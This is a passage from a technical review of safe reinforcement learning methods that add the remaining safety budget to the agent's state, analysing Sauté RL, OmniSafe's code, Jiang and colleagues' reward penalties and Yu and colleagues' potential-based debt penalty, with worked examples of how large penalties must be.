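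Compared with a Lagrangian method, this approach has no multiplier to learn and needs only one critic. A Lagrangian method that uses a critic for the reward usually trains a second one to estimate the expected cost. In a Sauté MDP, the value function takes the remaining safety budget as an input, so it already reflects the risk of exceeding it.

In the junction example, the shortcut uses 2 units of budget and earns 10, while the detour uses none and earns 4. A robot that arrives with 2 units left can earn $\max(10, 4) = 10$. With nothing left, the shortcut would bring its balance to $-2$, so the most it can earn is $\max(-n, 4) = 4$. The optimal policy takes the shortcut only when the budget allows it, and any $n \ge 0$ produces that policy. But this calculation assumes that the penalty applies to the step that overspends, and the formula for $\tilde r_n$ implies otherwise.

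### The wrapper and the last step of an episode

The wrapper that tracks the balance also reshapes the reward. Its `reset` function restores the full balance when an episode begins, and its `step` function updates the balance after each action and replaces the reward with a penalty if the budget is spent. The learning algorithm does not change, so Sootla and colleagues could combine the wrapper with PPO, TRPO and SAC, as well as MBPO and PETS, two methods that learn a model of the environment and use it to choose or improve actions. They still measure performance by the original reward because the reshaped one combines task performance with safety.

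The order of operations inside `step` matters because the formula tests $z_t$, the balance before the action. In a task that never ends, this only delays the penalty by one step. But in an episode of $T$ steps, no reward depends on $z_T$, so overspending on the last step is not penalized. If the choice at the junction is the last step, a robot with no budget left takes the shortcut, earns a reward of 10 and finishes 2 over budget, however large $n$ is.

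In the reward-maximising version in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla and colleagues require $z_T \ge 0$ at the end of a finite episode, but their reward tests $z_t$, so it doesn't penalise overspending on the last step. They write that the problem approaches the one with the almost-sure constraint as the penalty goes to infinity. For the formula as printed, that is false whenever the agent can profit from such overspending. The $z_t$ may be a misprint, because the formula lists $z_{t+1}$ among the reward's arguments.

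The code avoids the problem. The published `step` function for Sauté RL computes the new balance before it shapes the reward. OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library with its own version of the method, likewise subtracts the cost first and then tests the new balance. The reward that matches this order is

$$\tilde r_n(s, z, a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z' \ge 0, \\ -n & \text{if } z' < 0, \end{cases} \qquad z' = \frac{z - l(s,a)}{\gamma_l}.$$

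With this version, the overspending step itself earns the penalty, even if it is the last.

The penalty size is configurable in both implementations. The basic Sauté code assumes that the lowest possible reward is zero. A replacement reward of zero is as weak a deterrent as ending the episode. Sootla and colleagues choose a different value for some tasks. For the double pendulum, where ordinary rewards lie roughly between 0 and 1, they set the penalty to $n = 200$.

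Three details of OmniSafe's code can change what the agent learns. First, the code keeps the ordinary reward only while the balance is strictly above zero, so an agent that uses exactly its budget receives the penalty. A robot that arrives at the junction with nothing left can't avoid the penalty, and a robot with 2 units left must take the detour to avoid it. When costs come in whole units, setting the budget to 2.5 instead of 2 solves this.

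Another is the way OmniSafe converts the budget when costs are discounted. For an episode of $H$ steps, it replaces $d$ with

$$d' = \frac{d}{H} \cdot \frac{1 - \gamma_l^H}{1 - \gamma_l},$$

which is the discounted total of a cost that accrues evenly at $d/H$ per step. With $\gamma_l = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 becomes 2.5. A robot that incurs no cost for 367 steps and then 1 unit at each of the remaining 633 has a discounted total just under 2.5. It never receives a penalty, although its undiscounted cost is 633. A factor very close to 1 avoids this. Exactly 1, the value in all of Sootla and colleagues' experiments, makes the formula divide by zero.

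Finally, when an episode ends, OmniSafe resets the balance to 1 before attaching it to the episode's last observation. This is harmless if the task is really over, but many algorithms treat a time limit as an interruption and use the critic's estimate at the last observation in place of the rewards that would have followed. Such an algorithm would estimate the future rewards of an agent that has overspent as if it had its whole budget left.

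### What the theorems prove

Sootla and colleagues prove three theorems. Theorem 1 concerns environments without randomness, where each policy has a single return and a single total cost. In these environments, a policy that is optimal for the constrained problem, its Lagrangian max-min form or the unconstrained problem with reward $\tilde r_\infty$ is optimal for all three. This is because the Lagrangian form and the sum of reshaped rewards both equal the ordinary return if the policy stays within budget and $-\infty$ if it does not. The theorem tacitly assumes that some policy can stay within budget. Otherwise every policy scores $-\infty$ and counts as optimal for the two unconstrained problems, while the constrained problem has no solution.

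The equivalence with the Lagrangian form does not extend to random costs. The robot whose total cost is 0 or 50 with equal probability has a mean cost of 25, which equals its budget, so the Lagrangian form with an average-cost constraint equals the ordinary return. But the expected sum of $\tilde r_\infty$ is $-\infty$, because half the trajectories exceed the budget.

Theorem 2 allows randomness and covers the Sauté MDP with finite $n$. In terms of rewards, its assumptions are as follows:

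- The reshaped reward is bounded, measurable and upper semicontinuous. Upper semicontinuity means, roughly, that where the reward jumps, it takes the higher of the values on either side.
- The set of actions is compact, which for continuous actions usually means closed and bounded.
- The transitions are weakly continuous: a small change in the state, balance or action changes the distribution of the next state and balance only slightly.

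Semicontinuity rules out problems in which no action is best. Suppose an agent with a budget of 1 chooses a number $a$ between 0 and 1, at a cost of $a$ and for a reward of $a$. If a final balance of zero counts as safe, the best choice is $a = 1$. If it counts as a violation, as in OmniSafe, choosing $a = 1$ incurs the penalty, and any smaller number is worse than a slightly larger one still below 1. No optimal policy then exists, although the practical loss is tiny because $a = 0.999$ earns almost the full reward of 1.

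Sootla and colleagues call the assumptions mild and give Gaussian transitions with continuous mean and variance as a case that satisfies the last assumption. But Gaussian noise smooths only the physical state. The next balance is a fixed function of the current balance, state and action, so the safety cost must also be continuous. The pendulum tasks meet this condition because their cost rises steadily from 0 at the edge of the unsafe range of angles to 1 in the middle. In the Safety Gym task, the robot incurs a cost for each step inside a marked area and none outside it, so the cost jumps at the border and the assumption can fail. With finitely many states and actions, these continuity conditions hold automatically.

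Under these assumptions, Theorem 2 has two conclusions. For every finite $n$, the best achievable value satisfies a Bellman equation,

$$V_n^*(s,z) = \max_a \Big[ \tilde r_n(s,z,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V_n^*(s',z') \Big],$$

and some optimal policy depends only on $s$ and $z$. And as $n$ grows, $V_n^*$ decreases monotonically to $V_\infty^*$, the best value under the infinite penalty. The Bellman equation gives a critic a well-defined target, and it means that the agent needs no memory beyond its balance. It concerns the exact value function, though. Whether a neural network learns a good approximation is a separate matter.

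The proof uses results by Hernandez-Lerma and Munoz de Ozak (1992), in *Discrete-Time Markov Control Processes with Discounted Unbounded Costs*. They minimise costs, so let $W_n$ be the lowest achievable expected task cost when the penalty is $n$. $W_n$ cannot decrease as $n$ grows, and it never exceeds $W_\infty$, the lowest cost under the infinite penalty. It therefore converges to some limit $u \le W_\infty$. Compactness allows exchanging this limit with the minimum over actions, so $u$ satisfies the Bellman equation of the limiting problem. Since $W_\infty$ is the smallest nonnegative solution of that equation, $u \ge W_\infty$, and hence $u = W_\infty$.

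There is a gap in how Sootla and colleagues apply this result. Hernandez-Lerma and Munoz de Ozak assume that from every state some policy has a finite expected cost. Sootla and colleagues say this holds because costs are bounded, which is true for each finite $n$. But the assumption fails in the limiting problem, where every state with $z < 0$ has an infinite cost under every policy. The gap looks repairable. With a compact action set, one can still exchange the limit and the minimum when values may be infinite, and the rest of the argument still holds.

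By Theorem 3, if the Sauté MDP with an infinite penalty ($n = \infty$) has an optimal policy with a finite value, that policy is also optimal among all policies that stay within the budget almost surely. A finite value means that the policy incurs the penalty with probability zero, so it stays within the budget almost surely. Every other policy that does so has the same return in the Sauté MDP as in the constrained problem, so none can have a higher return than the Sauté MDP's optimal policy. If no policy can stay within the budget almost surely, no policy has a finite value and the theorem does not apply.

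In slides for a conference talk, Sootla and colleagues summarise their theory as a guarantee of almost-sure safety. The guarantee holds for an exact optimum under an infinite penalty, but the algorithm trains with a finite penalty.

Theorem 2 does not close this distance, because it shows that values converge and leaves open whether the optimal policy at any finite $n$ is safe. For example, let a robot choose a speed $a$ between 0 and 1. It earns $4 + a$, but with probability $a^2$ it exceeds its budget and receives $-n$ instead. Only $a = 0$ is certain to be safe. The expected reward is

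$$(1 - a^2)(4 + a) - n a^2 = 4 + a - (n+4)a^2 - a^3,$$

which for large $n$ is highest near $a = 1/(2(n+4))$. With $n = 200$, the robot moves at a speed of about 1/408 and violates the budget roughly once in 166,000 episodes. Its expected reward exceeds the safe value of 4 by only about 0.001, and this excess vanishes as $n$ grows, just as the theorem requires. Yet at every finite $n$ the optimal policy has a positive probability of a violation.

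Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a large $n$ may fail to approximate the safe policy in some settings, and they refer to Hernandez-Lerma and Munoz de Ozak for details. The theorem on bounded approximations in that work also covers only values.

With finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length, a large enough $n$ makes every unsafe deterministic policy worse than the best safe one, provided that a safe policy exists and the penalty also applies to the last step. This is because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, and each unsafe one has a fixed, positive probability of a violation. However, it is hard to know how large $n$ must be.

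### How large the penalty must be

Suppose an agent makes one choice. A safe action pays 4. A risky action pays 10, but with probability $q$ it violates the budget and the agent receives $-n$ instead. The safe action is better only if

$$10(1-q) - nq < 4, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n > \frac{6}{q} - 10.$$

| Probability of a violation, $q$ | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | More than 50 |
| 1 in 100 | More than 590 |
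| 1 in 1,000 | More than 5,990 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | More than 5,999,990 |

The required penalty grows in inverse proportion to the risk. An agent with $n = 200$ accepts any risk below $6/210$, or about 2.9%. Under any finite penalty, a small enough risk of violation is worth taking. At the junction, any $n \ge 0$ was enough because the shortcut was certain to overspend when no budget was left.

Sauté RL applies the penalty at every remaining step, so the total penalty for a violation is usually much larger than $n$. This total shrinks as the episode nears its end, which makes late violations less strongly deterred. With 100 steps left, including the current one, and no discounting, the total is 20,000 at $n = 200$, and the tolerated risk in the same choice falls to about 0.03% even if later rewards are ignored. On the last step, the penalty applies only once, so the total is 200 and the tolerated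 risk is back at 2.9%.

According to the slides, $n$ is the method's only extra hyperparameter (a setting chosen by hand) and is "fairly easy to tune". This is plausible when reckless behaviour often exceeds the budget, but less so when accidents are rare, because the right value then depends on how likely they are and how much reward the risk brings, which are usually unknown beforehand. Choosing a very large $n$ to be safe also has a drawback, since Sootla and colleagues saw more outlying trajectories at 10,000 and above, which they attribute to numerical problems.

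Rare violations are also hard to learn from. If an agent tries the risky action 1,000 times at $q = 0.001$, it has a 37% chance of never seeing a violation. Its data then contain no penalty, so the choice of $n$ makes no difference.

### Discounting and late violations

The one-step example extends to whole trajectories. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the task never ends, and some policy that never exceeds the budget has value $V_{\text{safe}}$ from the starting state. Let $p_T$ be the probability that an optimal policy for the Sauté MDP with penalty $n$ has overspent by step $T$, meaning $z_T < 0$.

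The optimal policy's value is at least $V_{\text{safe}}$, because the safe policy is available and never incurs the penalty. An upper limit comes from the best case on each trajectory. Without a violation by step $T$, the return is at most $R/(1-\gamma)$. With one, the agent earns at most $R$ per step before step $T$ and exactly $-n$ per step from then on, which lowers the limit by $\gamma^T (n+R)/(1-\gamma)$. Together,

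$$V_{\text{safe}} \;\le\; \frac{R}{1-\gamma} - p_T\, \frac{\gamma^T (n+R)}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_T \;\le\; \frac{R - (1-\gamma)V_{\text{safe}}}{(n+R)\,\gamma^T}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the highest possible reward per step and the safe policy's discounted average reward per step. If this gap is small, the agent has little to gain from taking risks, and the bound is tight. A larger penalty also tightens the bound, in proportion to $n + R$. The factor $\gamma^T$ loosens it, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty.

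With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $V_{\text{safe}} = 80$ and $n = 200$, the numerator is 0.2. The probability of a violation is then at most about 0.7% by step 200 and 5.5% by step 400. From step 688 onward the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the probability, and at step 1,000 it is about 23. Lowering it to 1% at step 1,000 would require a penalty of about 463,000.

The proof uses the policy's optimality only to show that its value is at least $V_{\text{safe}}$. The bound therefore holds for any trained policy if $V_{\text{safe}}$ is replaced with that policy's own value under the reshaped reward. A policy whose value under this reward is 75 instead of 80 has at most a 0.9% chance of a violation by step 200.

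An upper bound can be loose, but late violations are a real weakness of a discounted penalty. Suppose a robot can skip a maintenance stop at the start. Skipping earns a reward of 1 on the first step instead of 0. Both choices then earn 1 per step, but without the stop the robot is certain to be over budget from step 1,000 on. Stopping has a value of 99. Skipping has a value of

$$100 - 100 \times 201 \times 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.13.$$

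So the optimal policy skips the stop and is certain to violate the budget 1,000 steps later. A penalty of 231 would be enough to make stopping optimal. If the violation came at step 2,000 instead, the penalty would have to be about 5.4 million, and no finite penalty is large enough for every delay. Theorem 3 avoids this problem by using an infinite penalty, which discounting cannot reduce.

In most experiments the episodes are finite, which removes very late violations but creates another difficulty, since the penalties stop when the episode does. In an episode of $H$ steps, a trajectory that overspends on the last step pays only once. If $V_{\max} = R(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$ is the highest possible return, the same argument gives

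$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \frac{V_{\max} - V_{\text{safe}}}{(n+R)\,\gamma^{H-1}}.$$

The bound is 64% for the double-pendulum episodes, which last 200 steps, if $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $n = 200$ and the safe policy earns 80% of the maximum. The 0.7% figure for step 200 was much lower because it was calculated with penalties that continue forever. How close a real policy comes to 64% depends on how much reward it can gain by taking risks in the last few steps. An agent that gains nothing from overspending near the end may have no violations.

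## Other penalties and the constraints they enforce

The total penalty in Sauté RL depends on when a trajectory exceeds its budget, but not on how far it goes over. If a penalty instead depends on the total cost, its shape determines which constraint the optimal policy meets. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) show which constraint each of several shapes enforces in episodes of fixed length.

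### Charging a violating trajectory for its whole cost

Their agent observes the cost so far, $c_t$, which is equivalent to observing the remaining budget as long as $d$ is fixed. In the main version, a trajectory with return $R$ and total cost $C$ has the reshaped return

$$\tilde R = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } C \le d, \\ R - \lambda C & \text{if } C > d, \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number. To spread this penalty over the steps of an episode, Jiang and colleagues use the reward

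$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } c_{t+1} \le d, \\ r_t - \lambda\, c_{t+1}/\gamma^t & \text{if } c_t \le d < c_{t+1}, \\ r_t - \lambda\, l_t/\gamma^t & \text{if } c_t > d. \end{cases}$$

The penalty at the step that exceeds the budget covers all the cost up to that point, and each later penalty covers only its own step's cost. The return multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which cancels the penalty's division by $\gamma^t$, so the penalties add up to exactly $\lambda C$.

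This removes two weaknesses of the Sauté penalty. The agent receives the same penalty for a violation on the last step as for an equally large one near the start, and it still has a reason to limit further violations after exceeding its safety budget.

However, dividing by $\gamma^t$ makes the penalty for the same cost grow over time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is about 7.5 times as large at step 200 as at step 0, and about 23,000 times as large at step 1,000. The agent sees the physical state and the cost so far but not the time, so the same observation and action can lead to very different rewards. The Bellman equation for these observations assumes that this does not happen. Adding the time step to the observation or setting $\gamma = 1$ fixes the problem.

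### How large λ must be

Averaged over trajectories, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[C\, \mathbf{1}[C > d]\big].$$

If $\lambda$ is infinite, the optimal policy is the best one that never exceeds the budget, provided such a policy exists. The same is true of Sauté RL with an infinite penalty.

For finite $\lambda$, let $\Psi^*$ be the highest expected return without any constraint and $\bar\Psi$ the highest among policies that never exceed the budget. The best safe policy pays no penalty, so the optimum of the penalised problem is at least $\bar\Psi$. The optimal policy's ordinary return is at most $\Psi^*$. The difference limits the penalty it can be paying:

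$$\mathbb{E}\big[C\, \mathbf{1}[C > d]\big] \le \frac{\Psi^* - \bar\Psi}{\lambda}.$$

Jiang and colleagues derive two guarantees from this. Every violating trajectory costs more than $d$, so the left side is at least $d\,\mathbb{P}(C > d)$. The optimal policy therefore meets the chance constraint $\mathbb{P}(C > d) \le \delta$ if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\Psi^* - \bar\Psi}{\delta d}.$$

For the average-cost constraint, they split the mean cost into a part from violating trajectories and a part from the others. The second part could be as large as $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[C\, \mathbf{1}[C \le d]]$, which leaves a margin of

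$$\phi^* = d - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[C\, \mathbf{1}[C \le d]\big]$$

for the first. A penalty weight of $\lambda \ge (\Psi^* - \bar\Psi)/\phi^*$ is therefore enough to keep the mean cost within $d$.

The junction example, in which a robot with a budget of 2 has already used 0 or 2 of it, shows how loose these bounds can be. A robot that has used its whole budget earns 4 from the detour. The shortcut would bring its total cost to 4, so it would earn $10 - 4\lambda$. Any $\lambda$ above 1.5 therefore makes the detour better, and violations stop. The optimal return is 10 without the constraint and 7 with it, so for $\delta = 0.05$ the chance bound is $3/(0.05 \times 2) = 30$, which is 20 times the 1.5 needed. The average-cost bound is infinite because the safe policy uses exactly 2 on every trip, which makes $\phi^*$ zero.

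A tighter chance bound would need more information than the two optimal returns and the budget. Suppose a risky action adds 3 to the return and slightly exceeds a budget of 2 in just over 5% of episodes. The expected penalty is then about $0.05 \times 2\lambda = 0.1\lambda$, so the agent takes the risk until $\lambda$ reaches almost 30. The difference between the optimal returns is again 3, but here the bound is nearly exact.

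The average-cost bound has a more basic weakness. Its margin $\phi^*$ depends on the policy that uses the most budget without exceeding it, even if that policy is useless for the task. If a robot can stand in a hazard until it has used exactly its full budget and then leave, the bound is infinite.

In the 2024 version of *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues say that a large enough penalty always produces a feasible policy, whereas a Lagrangian method lacks this guarantee. They are wrong about the Lagrangian method when the constraint is on average cost and some policy keeps its mean cost strictly below the budget. If that policy has mean cost $d - \epsilon$ and return $J_0$, then every policy that is optimal for the Lagrangian reward meets the constraint once $\lambda \ge (\Psi^* - J_0)/\epsilon$. At the junction,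 always taking the detour has a mean cost of 1 and a return of 4, so this bound is 6. The new penalty's advantage there is a higher return. A Lagrangian method with a fixed $\lambda$ above 3 takes the detour on every trip and earns 4, while the new penalty leaves the shortcut unpenalized for robots with enough budget left and earns 7.

They also argue that at equal $\lambda$ their penalty tends to give a lower total cost than the Lagrangian one. They prove that the Lagrangian policy has the lower (or equal) cost on trajectories within the budget, as measured by $\mathbb{E}[C\,\mathbf{1}[C \le d]]$. Their argument from this result to total cost is only intuitive, and it can fail. Suppose the budget is 25 and one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 20, or 26 in 1% of cases, while the other has no reward or cost. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first action's expected Lagrangian penalty is about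 2, which exceeds its reward, so the agent avoids it. Under the new penalty, the expected penalty is only 0.026, so the agent takes the action, with a mean cost of about 20 and occasional violations.

### Meeting a constraint and being optimal under it

Both bounds guarantee only that the resulting policy is feasible, and it may earn much less than the constraint allows. In the one-off choice between a crowded corridor (reward 1, cost 50) and an empty one (no reward or cost), with a budget of 25, the best policy under the average-cost constraint flips a coin and earns 1/2 on average. Under the new penalty, the crowded corridor is worth $1 - 50\lambda$, so the agent always takes it when $\lambda$ is below 0.02 and never when $\lambda$ is above that. The bound of Jiang and colleagues is 0.04 here, so the policy it produces is safe but earns nothing.

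An example in the 2024 version has the same problem. Two routes each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, a third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, and the average cost may be at most 4. Jiang and colleagues require every route to have a probability of at least 0.1. With their penalty, the agent then takes the third route 80% of the time once $\lambda$ reaches 1.1, while a Lagrangian method needs 2.6. This policy earns 4 at a mean cost of 3.4 (not 3.8, as they write). They call the infinite penalty of Sauté RL too conservative because the resulting policy earns only 3, but they drop the minimum probability for Sauté RL. Without that minimum, the agent would also take the third route every time under their own penalty. The extra reward comes from the minimum probability, which forces 20% of trajectories onto the routes that exceed the budget. Choosing the third route half the time would meet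 the average-cost constraint exactly and earn 5.5.

Two other penalties come with a stronger kind of result. One charges every violating trajectory the same amount. In an episode of $H$ steps, the step that exceeds the budget pays $\lambda$ for itself and for each step before it, and every later step pays another $\lambda$, again with the division by $\gamma^t$. The total is always $\lambda H$, so the agent maximises

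$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda H\, \mathbb{P}(C > d).$$

Let $\delta_\lambda$ be the violation probability of an optimal policy for this objective. No policy with the same or a lower violation probability can earn more reward, because it would score higher on the penalised objective. The optimal policy for this objective is therefore also optimal under the chance constraint with $\delta = \delta_\lambda$. The same argument as before gives $\delta_\lambda \le (\Psi^* - \bar\Psi)/(\lambda H)$.

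The other penalty, $\lambda(C-d)^+$, applies only to the amount by which $C$ exceeds $d$. By the same reasoning, a policy that is optimal with this penalty is also optimal under the constraint $\mathbb{E}[(C-d)^+] \le \beta_\lambda$, where $\beta_\lambda$ is the policy's expected excess. This expected excess is at most $(\Psi^* - \bar\Psi)/\lambda$.

| Penalty for a trajectory with $C > d$ | What it limits | Penalty for barely exceeding the budget | Penalty for one more unit of cost |
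|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Any chance of a violation | Infinite | No change |
| $\lambda C$ | $\mathbb{E}[C\,\mathbf{1}[C>d]]$ | About $\lambda d$ | $\lambda$ |
| $\lambda H$ | $\mathbb{P}(C>d)$ | $\lambda H$ | None |
| $\lambda(C-d)$ | $\mathbb{E}[(C-d)^+]$ | Almost none | $\lambda$ |

Penalizing the whole cost when $C > d$ combines the constant and excess penalties, because $C = d + (C - d)$. By the argument above, it gives an optimal policy under a limit on $\mathbb{E}[C\,\mathbf{1}[C>d]]$, which is not a constraint people usually want to impose.

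These optimality results are limited because the user chooses $\lambda$ and only then finds out which $\delta$ or $\beta$ it corresponds to. Some levels may be unattainable. With a constant penalty at the junction, a robot with no safety budget left takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 6 and the detour if it is above 6, so the violation probability is 1/2 or 0. A user who accepts violations on a quarter of all trips could have a policy that earns 8.5, but this policy is optimal only at a penalty of exactly 6, where it is no better than any other way of choosing when no budget is left. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that equivalence holds at some levels.

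The limit on expected excess differs from a CVaR constraint, although Jiang and colleagues call it one. CVaR is the average cost of the worst trajectories, and computing it involves a search over the threshold $\nu$, which the excess penalty fixes at $d$. Suppose the budget $d$ is 25 and the limit on expected excess is 0.95. A policy that costs 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and nothing otherwise breaks this limit with an expected excess of 0.975, but the worst 5% of its episodes cost only 20 on average, which is within the budget. A policy that always costs 25.9 has an acceptable expected excess of 0.9, but its CVaR is 25.9 at every level, which is over the budget.

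If reward and cost share the discount factor $\gamma$, the excess penalty has the practical advantage that the agent does not need to know the time step. The penalty can be $\lambda(l_t - z_t)$ at the step that exceeds the budget and $\lambda l_t$ at each later step, where $z_t$ is the rescaled remaining budget of Sauté RL. The discounted sum of these penalties is $\lambda(C-d)^+$, and neither formula contains the time step.

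### Gridworld and highway experiments

Jiang and colleagues test the whole-cost penalty in two algorithms. Safe DQN extends deep Q-learning (DQN), which trains a network to estimate the value of each action. Safe SAC extends soft actor-critic. Besides applying the penalty, it trains two extra critics to predict future cost and allows only actions for which the cost so far plus the higher of the two predictions stays within budget. When the current policy is unsafe, its training step switches from raising reward to lowering cost.

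Both algorithms start with a fairly large $\lambda$. After each batch of episodes, they multiply it by 0.95 if the highest recent cost was within the budget, but never let it fall below a fixed minimum. They never raise it again, so the agent can get stuck violating the budget. At the junction, a $\lambda$ that starts at 2 would fall to 1.47 after six cuts (counting a trip that uses exactly its budget as safe). A robot with no budget left would then prefer the shortcut, and $\lambda$ would stay at 1.47 however many violations followed.

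The gridworld is 8 by 8 cells and has 18 pits. The agent earns 100 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step, and each pit it crosses costs between 1 and 1.5. With a budget of 2, it can cross at most one pit. The two new algorithms, Safe SAC and Safe DQN, both met the limit on mean cost after about 1,000 episodes and reached similar rewards, though Safe SAC did so sooner. Jiang and colleagues compared them with two methods that turn the limit on total cost into limits on single decisions. The method based on Lyapunov functions earned more reward, but its mean cost was over twice the budget. The other, based on estimates of past cost called backward value functions, converged last and did not meet the limit.

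This gridworld also lies outside the theory behind the penalty. On 5% of steps, a random move replaces the one the agent chose, so every policy has some small probability of slipping into two pits. No policy is certain to stay within budget, $\bar\Psi$ does not exist, and neither bound on $\lambda$ applies. The argument still works if we compare with a policy $\pi_0$ that violates only rarely:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[C\,\mathbf{1}[C>d]\big] \le \frac{\Psi^* - J_r(\pi_0)}{\lambda} + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[C\,\mathbf{1}[C>d]\big].$$

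A large $\lambda$ then brings the cost of violations close to the lowest achievable level, which may or may not satisfy the constraint.

In the highway task, the agent drives a car on a four-lane road among 50 other vehicles. The cost is the time it spends above a certain speed in the rightmost lane, with a budget of 8 in the 2024 version. Safe SAC earned high rewards within the budget. Safe DQN converged slowly, and it failed in a related task about merging into traffic. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the number of combinations of state and accumulated cost. In two robot navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, Safe SAC had the highest reward among the methods that met the budget of 15. CPO earned about as much reward but exceeded the budget.

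An ablation compares plain SAC, SAC with the cost so far and the action filter, and the full Safe SAC, which adds the penalty. In the gridworld, only the full method combined good performance with an acceptable cost. On the highway, the version without the penalty was safe but overcautious, and adding the penalty corrected this. The penalty therefore seems to matter, although it was not tested without the filter. Its size matters too. In the gridworld, fixed values of 1, 5 and 10 all worked, while 0.001 was hardly different from no penalty. On the highway, only 1 worked well, and higher values made the agent avoid nearly all violations but earn less reward. Jiang and colleagues list this need for tuning as a limitation.

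All these results are averages over five runs, and the main measure of safety is mean cost. They support the claim about average-cost constraints but give little evidence about how many trajectories exceed the budget. The CVaR comparison is also a weak test. In Safety Gym, Safe SAC performed about as well as WCSAC, a method designed for CVaR, but Jiang and colleagues ran WCSAC at an almost risk-neutral setting, where it mostly controls the mean.

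### A penalty built from differences

A task that never ends has no final total to penalise. Yu and colleagues consider such tasks under a limit on the average cost per step. Their extra state variable is a kind of debt, with the opposite sign to a remaining budget. If the allowance is $b$ per step, the debt starts at zero and changes by

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + l_t - b,$$

apart from rounding to a fine grid. It rises when the agent spends more than its allowance and falls, possibly below zero, when it spends less. The reshaped reward is

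$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(y_t) - \Phi(y_{t+1}),$$

where $\Phi$, called a potential, assigns a penalty to each level of debt. The agent pays when its debt grows and gets the payment back when its debt shrinks.

Over $T$ steps, every intermediate value of $\Phi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Since $\Phi(0) = 0$, only the last one survives:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - \Phi(y_{T+1}).$$

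The agent receives feedback at every step, but because the sum telescopes, its total penalty depends only on the debt it has at the end. The penalties of Jiang and colleagues have the same structure apart from discounting. For the excess penalty, for example, the potential is $\lambda(c-d)^+$, where $c$ is the cost so far. For the constant penalty, the potential also depends on time. It is 0 until the cost passes $d$, and from then on it is $\lambda$ times the number of steps taken so far in the episode, so it reaches $\lambda H$ only at the end.

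Yu and colleagues use a Huber potential, which starts as a parabola and continues as a straight line:

$$\Phi(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y \le 0, \\ \Lambda y^2/(2W) & \text{if } 0 < y \le W, \\ \Lambda (y - W/2) & \text{if } y > W. \end{cases}$$

The penalty's slope rises steadily from 0 to $\Lambda$ as the debt grows from 0 to $W$, then stays at $\Lambda$. With $\Lambda = 4$ and $W = 100$, one more unit of debt adds 0.02 to the penalty when the agent has no debt, 2.02 at a debt of 50, and 4 at any debt above 100. A pure parabola would add about 200 at a debt of 5,000. Yu and colleagues need the reward at each step to stay bounded because their bound on the reward lost during learning grows with the size of that per-step reward.

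The slope of the potential acts as a Lagrange multiplier. For a small change in debt, the reshaped reward is approximately

$$r_t - \Phi'(y_t)\,(l_t - b),$$

which is the Lagrangian reward with $\lambda = \Phi'(y_t)$. While the debt is between 0 and $W$, this multiplier is proportional to the accumulated overspending, just as in the ordinary Lagrangian update. What differs is what the agent can plan for. In a Lagrangian method the multiplier changes from outside, so the agent plans with a reward that will soon be out of date. With the debt in the state, the reward function never changes, and the agent can work out in advance how spending now will affect the price of spending later.

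Keeping the reward fixed allows a proof of faster learning. Yu and colleagues divide the endless task into planning episodes of $H$ steps, which adds an error of order $T/H$. In an earlier Lagrangian algorithm of this kind, updating the multiplier once per episode adds another error of order $\sqrt{HT}$. Longer episodes reduce the first error but increase the second, so the total is smallest, of order $T^{2/3}$, when $H \approx T^{1/3}$. A fixed reward removes the second error, so episodes can be $\sqrt{T}$ steps long and the total falls to order $\sqrt{T}$.

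The resulting theorem bounds both the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with the best stationary policy that meets the constraint, and the cumulative violation, which is the total cost minus the total allowance. With high probability, both are at most of order $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the task. If a run is 100 times as long, the bound on the average excess cost per step is about a tenth as large, compared with a little over a fifth under the $T^{2/3}$ rate.

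The proof first shows that regret plus $\Phi(y_{T+1})$ is of order $\sqrt{T}$. Because $\Phi$ is never negative, this bounds the regret. It does not by itself bound the debt, because an agent that overspends could earn more reward than the best feasible policy, making its regret large and negative. The final slope $\Lambda$ prevents this. The optimal Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$ is the most reward that an extra unit of spending can bring in the long run, so with a slope below $\lambda^*$ an agent could gain by running up debt forever. If some policy keeps its average cost at least $\kappa$ below the allowance, then $\lambda^* \le 1/\kappa$. Yu and colleagues set $\Lambda = 2/\kappa$, so the penalty for a large debt always exceeds the reward the agent can gain from it.

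The algorithm needs the reward and cost functions, $\kappa$, and two numbers that describe how much the starting state matters under the best policy. It works only with finitely many states and takes on the order of $S^2 A\, T^{5/2}$ arithmetic operations, for $S$ states and $A$ actions. Yu and colleagues tested it for 32,000 steps on a small chain of states, where it had lower regret and violation than the earlier Lagrangian algorithm. For this test they replaced some of the constants from the theory with smaller ones.

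The guarantee still applies only to the average cost. Low costs early in a run can offset high costs later, and the debt at the end can be positive. The guarantee therefore suits a limit on average power consumption better than a limit on collisions.

### When the simulator may be wrong

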